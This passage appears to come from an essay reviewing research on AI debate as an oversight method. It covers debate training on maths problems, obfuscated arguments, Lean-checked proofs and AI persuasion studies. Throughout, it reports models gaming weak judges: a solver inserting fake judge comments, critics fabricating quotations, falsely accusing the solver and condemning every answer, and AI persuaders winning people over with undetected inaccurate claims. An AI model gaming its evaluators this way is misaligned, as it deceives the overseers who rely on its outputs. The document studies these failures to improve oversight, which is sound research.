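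Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. This is a fairly weak test, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is to compare debate with the judge answering alone. When questions were about a text hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text questions with no hidden text, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), but the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse with a debate than without one.

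Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. If later rounds don't affect the verdict, the debaters are probably not narrowing down the dispute as they should in a recursive debate, and an obfuscated argument would have no chance to take effect.

Neither team trained its debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate a copy of itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, and they again hid the story from it. On 433 test questions, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants did not raise it.

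Arnesen and colleagues also separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the debaters answering each other. Averaged over training, judges were right in 68 percent of ordinary consultancies and 77 percent of debates. They were right 75 percent of the time when they read two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. The replies therefore added about 2 points at most, and judges were just as accurate in debates without replies. Training led the debaters to quote 96 percent more words from the story. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might still learn to use obfuscated arguments.

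More recent experiments are closer to how debate is meant to be used. Usually one model writes its own solution to an open question and another criticises it, so neither model has to defend an assigned answer. The judge often sees everything the debaters see. Researchers increasingly measure whether the solutions improve, as well as whether the judge's verdicts do.

### Training on mathematics at Google DeepMind

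In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model trains for a long time against a weaker judge. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reward hacking is learning to earn the reward without doing the task well, and it is called judge hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

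The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in a well-known American school competition. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique before the judge decided. Alice and Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 percent of the test problems and did not change during training. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

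Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points, or about 45 percent, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The difference was larger after Alice's accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with debate her accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

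Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90 percent of solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all by 60 percent. The judge also became less careful, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice did not develop these habits, although she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

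Bob, however, learned to hack the judge. In early trials with no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, and they consider judge hacking the default result of debate training without a restriction of this kind. One set of instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he was rewarded when the judge rejected them, so he learned to attack nearly everything.

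Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that Bob's honesty does not matter much in itself, because the developers keep only Alice's first answer and use Bob to make sure it survives the strongest possible attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less comfortable with what Bob wrote, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. They also worry that a word limit could prevent him from explaining a subtle flaw. A limit would be especially awkward for long arguments, where identifying the bad step might take much more than 150 words.

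Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answer to 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply had made no difference with the normal judge, but it made the weakened judge more reliable. It also raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

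Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to the situation that obfuscation creates. They used the correct answers to train Bob to say whether Alice's solutions were right, and Bob learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, progress was slow. So a model may be able to recognise a wrong answer well before it can learn to persuade a judge that the answer is wrong. But Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy, and they did not check whether Bob failed to find the mistakes or found them but failed to persuade the judge.

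Even without that uncertainty, the main experiment would probably have missed obfuscation. Bob could read Alice's whole solution before he replied. She could skip steps, but she could not withhold most of her argument until Bob had chosen a branch. The judge also ruled on her final answer rather than on one disputed step. If Bob found an error in her working, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong.

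### Better answers from a deceived judge

A second experiment in training debaters, from July 2026, produced better solutions but a worse judge. It used harder problems from MATH, another collection of competition questions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter version of the debate, the critic replied once to a solution. In the longer version, the solver answered the critique and the critic then had the last word. The experiment compared both versions with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the correct answers.

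Accuracy on new problems rose under every training method. With the weak judge, training with debate did better than training with the judge alone and worse than training with the correct answers. But after about 50 of the 100 training steps in the longer version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It often agreed with the solver at first, then reversed itself in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

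The solver could keep improving while the judge got worse because training only requires correct solutions to earn more than incorrect ones on average. Suppose 80 percent of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 20 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the incorrect ones. The judge's verdict is then right only 35 percent of the time, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as an incorrect one to earn the reward.

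Each method was run only once, so the differences between methods may partly reflect chance. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had already nearly mastered the problems. They think this is why the researchers handicapped it by limiting its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, roughly 500 to 600 words. The DeepMind model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising.

The critic's behaviour resembles claiming that every argument contains a flaw somewhere, a tactic that a cautious judge would encourage. It is still judge hacking, because the critic won by attacking short solutions that a competent judge could have checked. To show obfuscation, the researchers would have had to find incorrect solutions that the critic recognised as wrong but whose flaws it could not identify.

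### Choosing the best of many answers

Training is expensive, so in July 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated it by generating many answers and selecting the ones that would earn the most reward. For each question, the debating model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model then judged every combination. Selecting the best of ten solutions pushes the solver towards whatever the judge rewards, as training would, and selecting the most damaging critiques does the same for the critic.

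The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, which answered only yes or no. It covered 28 questions drawn from programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. The researchers chose questions on which the debating model was right no more than 60 percent of the time.

On programming tasks, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. With a critic, selection raised accuracy instead, and adding a reply to the critic raised it further. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, and a reply again helped. On the formal proofs, a critic reduced judge hacking, but a reply made the results worse. Giving the solver more room to think helped more than debate did on the proofs, but less on programming and the puzzles.

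The null result concerned self-play, in which both sides improve against each other. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference over ordinary ones, and neither did selecting the best replies. In a follow-up analysis, much of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them. Choosing the most damaging ones added little, except on programming problems where the critiques received replies.

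This seems to conflict with the DeepMind study, where preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn performed no better than the judge alone, or worse. One possible explanation is that ten samples put much less pressure on a solver than thousands of training steps. The Arcadia researchers suggest that a trained critic may become necessary only once the solver has learned to exploit an ordinary one. Their results also had wide margins of error, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit.

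One of their examples shows what persuaded the judge. The solver had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network of arms that meet in the middle. The solver's formula was wrong, giving 6 for two arms of one point each. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and so exposed no error, and the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being right. After a stronger critique that gave the answer as 4, the judge put the chance at zero. The correct answer is 5, because the first move from the centre always reaches the end of one arm, and reaching the end of the other takes four more moves on average. The stronger critic was right that the formula failed, but persuaded the judge with a faulty calculation.

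The other example looks more like obfuscation. A program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine for processing a number of items. It searched as if the cost always fell to a single lowest point and then rose. The strongest critic recognised that this might not be true, but could not find an input on which the program failed. The critic proposed one, but its own calculation showed that the program handled that input correctly.

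However, an example that exposes the flaw is not hard to construct. Suppose one machine processes ten items and costs 100, while the other processes one item and costs 1. Eleven of the small machines can process eleven items for 11, but the program's search skips this option and returns 101. So the critic had found the flaw and only lacked an example to demonstrate it. Arcadia had turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money, and a few lines of code could have found an example by checking the program's answers against every possible mix of machines. An argument would have to survive a much more thorough search than the critic's to count as obfuscated.

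### When a critic helps a weak judge

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, Palaestra Research, June 2026) tested several pairs of models without training any of them. One model wrote a solution, a copy of it decided whether to agree, and both then explained their positions to a weaker judge. The study also tested consultancy, in which the first model defended its solution with no critic, and a setup in which the judge saw only the solution.

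The main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is right 60.8 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Macro-F1, debate | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, solution alone | Accuracy gain, debate over consultancy |
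|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 | 10.8 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 1.5 (not significant) |
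| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.6 (not significant) |

Debate improved accuracy over consultancy in five of the eight cases, mostly because judges rejected more incorrect solutions. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did as well with the solution alone as with debate, so the consultant's extra arguments seem to have lowered its accuracy. Replies after the critic's opening statement made little difference.

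Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge is able to check the critic's claims. Even then, the judge often seemed to follow the critic without checking. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop may be because the questions critics get wrong are harder.

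One reader objected that this was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate, because the critic could agree with the solver and wasn't trained to win. The difference also matters for obfuscation, because a judge who trusts the critic can benefit from the critic's suspicions even when the critic can't explain them. That advantage would probably disappear if training rewarded the critic for objecting to everything, and the DeepMind experiment shows that a critic can learn to do this quickly.

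### The first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

None of these studies used a protocol designed to deal with obfuscation. Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate, and it failed. They used the same reading questions as Khan and colleagues, and the prover's main claim was that a particular answer was correct. Stronger commercial models, which they called the oracle, judged the last claim in place of a human.

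Both players started as copies of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small language model. The estimator learned after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, in line with the theoretical suggestion that the estimator should adapt faster. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear upward trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's.

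In the transcripts, the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In one debate by a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it was given the passage. Training runs with 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models did not solve the problem. The largest run took four days to complete 120 rounds.

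Guan and Hou blame the failure on a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that it is structural and not only a result of the models' size. Their evidence does not establish this, because the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. The prover could not reliably write relevant subclaims, let alone build a stable argument from them.

The estimator's training also differed from the theory. Guan and Hou trained it directly on the oracle's true-or-false labels for each subclaim, instead of on what it won or lost against the prover. Direct labels should have made learning easier. If the estimator still could not learn to give good probabilities, the incentives of debate cannot be the cause, because its training did not use them. The cause was probably the small models, the poor subclaims or errors in the labels.

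The result is evidence against the protocol working easily in practice. It also gives a weak reason to doubt that training can find a good estimator, but it is almost no evidence about whether capable models would reach the honest equilibrium. It is no evidence about obfuscation, as Guan and Hou accept. They kept the trees shallow, planted no hidden flaws and did not measure whether anyone used such flaws.

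### An experiment that could detect obfuscation

Existing studies mostly report average accuracy over many questions, which is a poor way to look for a rare failure. Suppose obfuscation occasionally defeats the honest debater and lowers the judge's accuracy from 77 to 75 percent. Researchers would need about 7,000 debates with obfuscation and 7,000 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop. If they instead chose cases where obfuscation should matter, and the honest debater's success rate fell from 70 to 30 percent, fewer than 30 debates of each kind would be enough.

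Selecting these cases means finding out what the debaters know before they debate:

1. **Find false conclusions with a known flaw.** The researchers need an argument for each conclusion and a reliable way to tell which steps are false.
2. **Test the debaters privately.** Fresh copies of the model say whether the conclusion is true and which step they would dispute. The researchers keep an argument only if the copies confidently reject its conclusion but pick out a false step no more often than chance.
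3. **Allow a longer search.** The copies try again with, say, ten and then 100 times as much computation. If they now find the flaw, the argument was obfuscated only for debaters with the smaller budget.
4. **Write matching honest arguments.** These should have the same length, structure and style, but no false steps. Without them, a judge could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

The researchers could then run each debate about a false conclusion four ways, changing only what Bob knows and how good the judge is.

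| | Judge who never errs on a leaf | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob knows where the flaw is** | Alice should lose | Alice's wins come from judge hacking or from Bob's failure to explain the flaw |
| **Bob does not know** | Alice's wins come from obfuscation | Either cause is possible |

Researchers can use a judge that never errs if they have the correct answer to every leaf and a program to look it up. Comparing the two rows in the first column would measure the damage from obfuscation without any effect from judge hacking.

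Factoring would make a good initial check that the experiment can detect obfuscation. Researchers could multiply two ten-digit primes and tell both debaters that the product is not prime. Alice nevertheless claims that it has no factor below 10 billion, and divides the numbers up to that limit into 1,000 ranges. Bob picks a range, Alice divides it again, and after four rounds they reach a single number that the judge can test by division. Without a calculator, Bob should have almost no chance of picking a range that contains a factor in every round. If he can run code, he can factor the product quickly and the obfuscation no longer works. An experiment that found no difference between these two versions would be too weak to support conclusions about harder subjects.

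For more ordinary questions, the researchers could reverse Khan and colleagues' arrangement by telling both debaters that a conclusion was false, hiding the detailed records, and letting the judge look up any one record at the end. For example, the debate could be about the shops on the high street, with real accounts that only the judge may consult. This would show how debaters and judges behave when nobody can locate the error, but not how often a capable model can hide an error through difficulty alone when everyone has the same documents.

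A test of prover-estimator debate should also vary how stable the honest arguments are. If the theory is right, unstable arguments should take away most of an honest prover's reward without helping dishonest provers. Guan and Hou suggest postponing tests with deep trees and hidden flaws until the models can write coherent subclaims and estimate their probabilities, because poor play would otherwise hide the protocol's effect.

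We still don't know how often training would produce obfuscated arguments when nobody plants them. At regular points during training, researchers could collect the false arguments with which Alice won and repeat the private tests on each. If fresh copies can name the false step, she probably won through judge hacking or because Bob played badly. If the copies are sure that the conclusion is false but still cannot find the flaw after a much longer search, she has obfuscated. These tests would show what share of the wins came from obfuscation and whether that share grows with training. Barnes and Christiano did not have this figure in 2020.

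## What the problem implies for tools meant to favour truth

People have long hoped that open argument favours whoever is right. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this hope in his essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* (2017). The LessWrong reference page *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes him as calling logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", which does more for the good side of a conflict than for the bad side. Violence, rhetoric and storytelling are symmetric because they can serve either side equally well. Alexander claims this advantage for debate only when everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he allows that this may never happen. The page also cites a warning from Davis Kingsley that some methods favour the bad side.

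An asymmetric tool is a narrower idea, since it concerns only truth. A method of argument is an asymmetric tool if an advocate defending a true claim wins more often than an opponent with equal skill, time and money. Coin tosses and shouting matches don't qualify, because they give the advocate of the true claim no advantage.

### Where the usual argument breaks

The usual case for treating reasoned debate as an asymmetric tool has five premises:

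1. Every argument for a false conclusion contains an error, which is either a false premise or a step that does not follow.
2. A competent opponent can find the error for about as much effort as it took to make the argument.
3. The opponent can show the error to the audience.
4. The audience then gives up the argument.
5. A sound argument contains no error for an opponent to find.

Logic guarantees that the error exists, but not that anyone can find it easily. In the factoring example, Alice needed only one sentence to make a claim whose error Bob could not locate without factoring RSA-2048. Most everyday errors are much easier to find, so people naturally assume that somebody will point out any mistake in an argument.

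Sound arguments lose their advantage too, because a search would probably find nothing in either case.

The Gish gallop and judge hacking undermine the case for debate at a different step. An opponent may have found the error but be unable to get the audience to see it or act on it.

### The cost of locating an error

How many steps an opponent has to check depends on how many can be false without making the conclusion false. For an argument with 10,000 steps and a false conclusion, the table shows roughly how many steps an opponent must check at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one.

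| False steps needed to overturn the conclusion | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 30 |

If a single error is enough to overturn a conclusion, the opponent has to check nearly every step, unless there is a way to go straight to the false one. An afternoon of spot checks may be enough if overturning the conclusion takes 1,000 errors. This suggests that a tool favours truth only on questions where errors are easy to locate or where the conclusion survives a few of them. Barnes and Christiano reached much the same condition for debates between AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to debates between people.

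An error is easy to locate if finding it takes much less work than making the argument. If a false argument takes an hour to write and a working year to refute, its author can write well over 1,000 more before the first refutation appears.

The condition applies to the best argument available on either side, so Bob's short proof that RSA-2048 is composite can settle the question even though Alice's case is too large to check. The condition is not sufficient, because the audience still has to accept corrections.

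### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If a step does not follow, the program identifies it, so nobody has to guess where the mistake is. The work of checking grows with the length of the proof. As long as the checking program works properly, an argument with a hidden false step cannot pass.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 mixed proofs of this kind with ordinary written ones. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant as 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, whereas mathematicians usually need months or years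 to review a major result. About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

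A single wrong sign invalidated three papers, as one would expect of arguments that need every step to be right. But somebody found the error within a day, so the papers were wrong without being obfuscated. The withdrawals do not show how many errors remain, because an error that nobody can locate does not lead to a withdrawal. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are more than half.

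Checking those will be slow. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said of an earlier set of research-level problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Some of the October manuscripts are hard even for experts to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". That remark expresses a suspicion without identifying a faulty step, and Bob can do no more than that against an obfuscated argument.

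Formally checking an argument can take much less time than finding it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

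A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from formal definitions, but not that the statement means what the accompanying paper claims. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch is probably not fatal, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.

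A similar dispute followed when OpenAI announced a result on Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month before releasing it. According to a hostile blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the committee's assessments of the main result mostly checked that the version written for Lean, a proof-checking program, matched the claims stated in words. The post rejects the claim that the result solves half of the official prize problem. Whether it does depends on the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean has not ended the disagreement, but it lets specialists look for an error in those parts instead of the whole proof.

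### Tests, quotations and long arguments

Tests can make errors in software just as easy to expose. A failed test supplies an input on which the program does the wrong thing, and anyone can run the test again. If the programmers have kept the old versions, they can also find the change that caused the failure. Suppose the program passed a test 1,000 changes ago and fails it now. Running the test on the middle version shows which half of the changes to search, and repeated halving will find the bad change in about ten tests.

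Tests are much better at showing how a program usually behaves than whether it ever misbehaves, because passing a test proves less than failing one. If a program passes tests on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. But a dishonest programmer could make it misbehave on just one of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit numbers. Trying them all would take almost 600 years at a billion tests per second. Somebody reading the code might notice the special case, but random tests almost certainly would not find it.

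Checking one quotation is easier still. The reader opens the cited page and compares the words, which is no harder when the rest of the argument is long and complicated. Misquotation can also have serious consequences for the author. Retraction Watch's *University press removes book about intelligent design for misquoting ID proponent* describes a case in which a publisher removed a book from its list. Quoting someone out of context takes a little longer to expose, because the reader has to read the surrounding pages.

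A quotation becomes hard to check when the author gives no source. To show that a politician never said something, a critic would have to search everything she ever said. Requiring a page number for every quotation makes the check quick again, and honest authors can easily comply because they already have the page.

A long historical or policy argument is a much less favourable case for debate. Suppose a historian argues that a port declined because a new railway bypassed it. Her argument has 40 steps, covering cargo records, wages, harbour dues and what the merchants would have done without the railway, and she is justifiably 98 percent confident of each. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 percent. A critic can truthfully say that she has probably made a mistake somewhere, but the critic has no idea where. The same would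 be true of an equally careful argument for a different cause.

The historian would do better to change her argument. If customs returns, newspaper advertisements and merchants' letters each show separately that trade moved to the railway, her conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. This makes her argument more stable, though it may still be wrong if all three kinds of evidence depend on the same unreliable harbour master.

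A government deciding whether to build a railway has an extra difficulty, since the effects lie in the future. It can sometimes run a small trial first, but building part of a railway bridge wouldn't show how much traffic the whole bridge would attract. The condition therefore gives little help with some of the decisions where people most want help.

### Objections to the condition

One might object that most public falsehoods are simple. Alexander's essay (audio version in SSC Podcast, 2020) begins with journalist Tim Harford's argument that people often respond more to a bold, memorable lie than to the fiddly facts that refute it. Anyone who cares can find the error in such a lie, so the problem lies with the audience.

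This is a fair description of much public argument, but obfuscation may become more common. In OpenAI's physics debates, it became clearly useful to dishonest debaters only after the rules had dealt with evasion and ambiguity. If better fact-checking made simple lies less effective, people who wanted to mislead would have more reason to use long arguments, which AI systems now make easy to produce. The evidence is still only a small number of debates between people, so this prediction is largely a guess.

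A harder objection to answer is that refusing long arguments also excludes true ones. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal proof. If Sutherland is right that most of the release is correct or fixable, a reader who ignored everything without a Lean proof would miss a lot of true mathematics.

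A journal or fact-checking organisation can avoid some of this work by recording such claims as undecided and checking the most important ones first. Alex Townsend of Cornell University made a related suggestion, that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts before the others. But "undecided" is little help to someone who has to act now. Authors can also do more of the work themselves by supplying page numbers, data or formal proofs, though this favours truth only if honest authors are able to do it. OpenAI can pay for 17 hours of computing much more easily than a historian can turn 40 judgements into code.

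Two people with different starting assumptions may also disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose a trial of a school reform produces a result that is four times as likely if the reform works as if it does not. A parent who began 80 percent confident that the reform works should now be 94 percent confident. Another who began at 10 percent should now be at 31 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, so an opponent who searched their arguments for errors would find none.

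More evidence can bring the parents closer together if they agree on what it means. After three more independent results of the same strength, one should be about 99.9 percent confident and the other about 97 percent. But they may never agree if one of them distrusts the people running the trials, or if they want different things from a school. The condition should therefore apply only to disputes that depend on an error. An asymmetric tool could expose a false statement about the trial, but it could not determine what the parents should want from a school.

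### Persuasion without an opponent

An advocate can be very persuasive without being right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, discussed it by text with one persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

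The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed.

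Volume seems to explain much of the difference. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75 percent. Participants also seemed largely unable to recognise false claims. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05.

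Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive effect. One-sided conversation of this kind looks like a symmetric tool, because an advocate could use it about as well for a false claim as for a true one. But the comparison of claims uses only 13 group averages, so it cannot establish that volume causes persuasion or that accuracy is irrelevant.

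The study measured how far opinions moved on policy questions that had no agreed right answer, so it does not show that the AI systems led people away from the truth. The accuracy of the AI systems also varied widely, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. We can infer little about whether a speaker is right from how persuasive they are.

It is also weak evidence against debate, because nobody argued the other side. The setting was closer to consultancy, where Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive speakers made judges less accurate. Researchers could test whether an opponent would help here by having equally fast AI systems argue opposite sides of questions with known answers.

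These were not obfuscated arguments either. The researchers used software to pick out each claim and check it with a web search, so many of the errors were easy to find one at a time. But the participants had only about 23 seconds per claim and no opponent to check the claims for them, which put them in much the same position as the audience of a Gish gallop.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But people often have to decide while an argument is still fresh and its effect is strongest, as a judge does when giving a verdict at the end of a debate. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the AI system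 increased the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Holland and colleagues point out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can influence what else the judge comes to believe by choosing which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.
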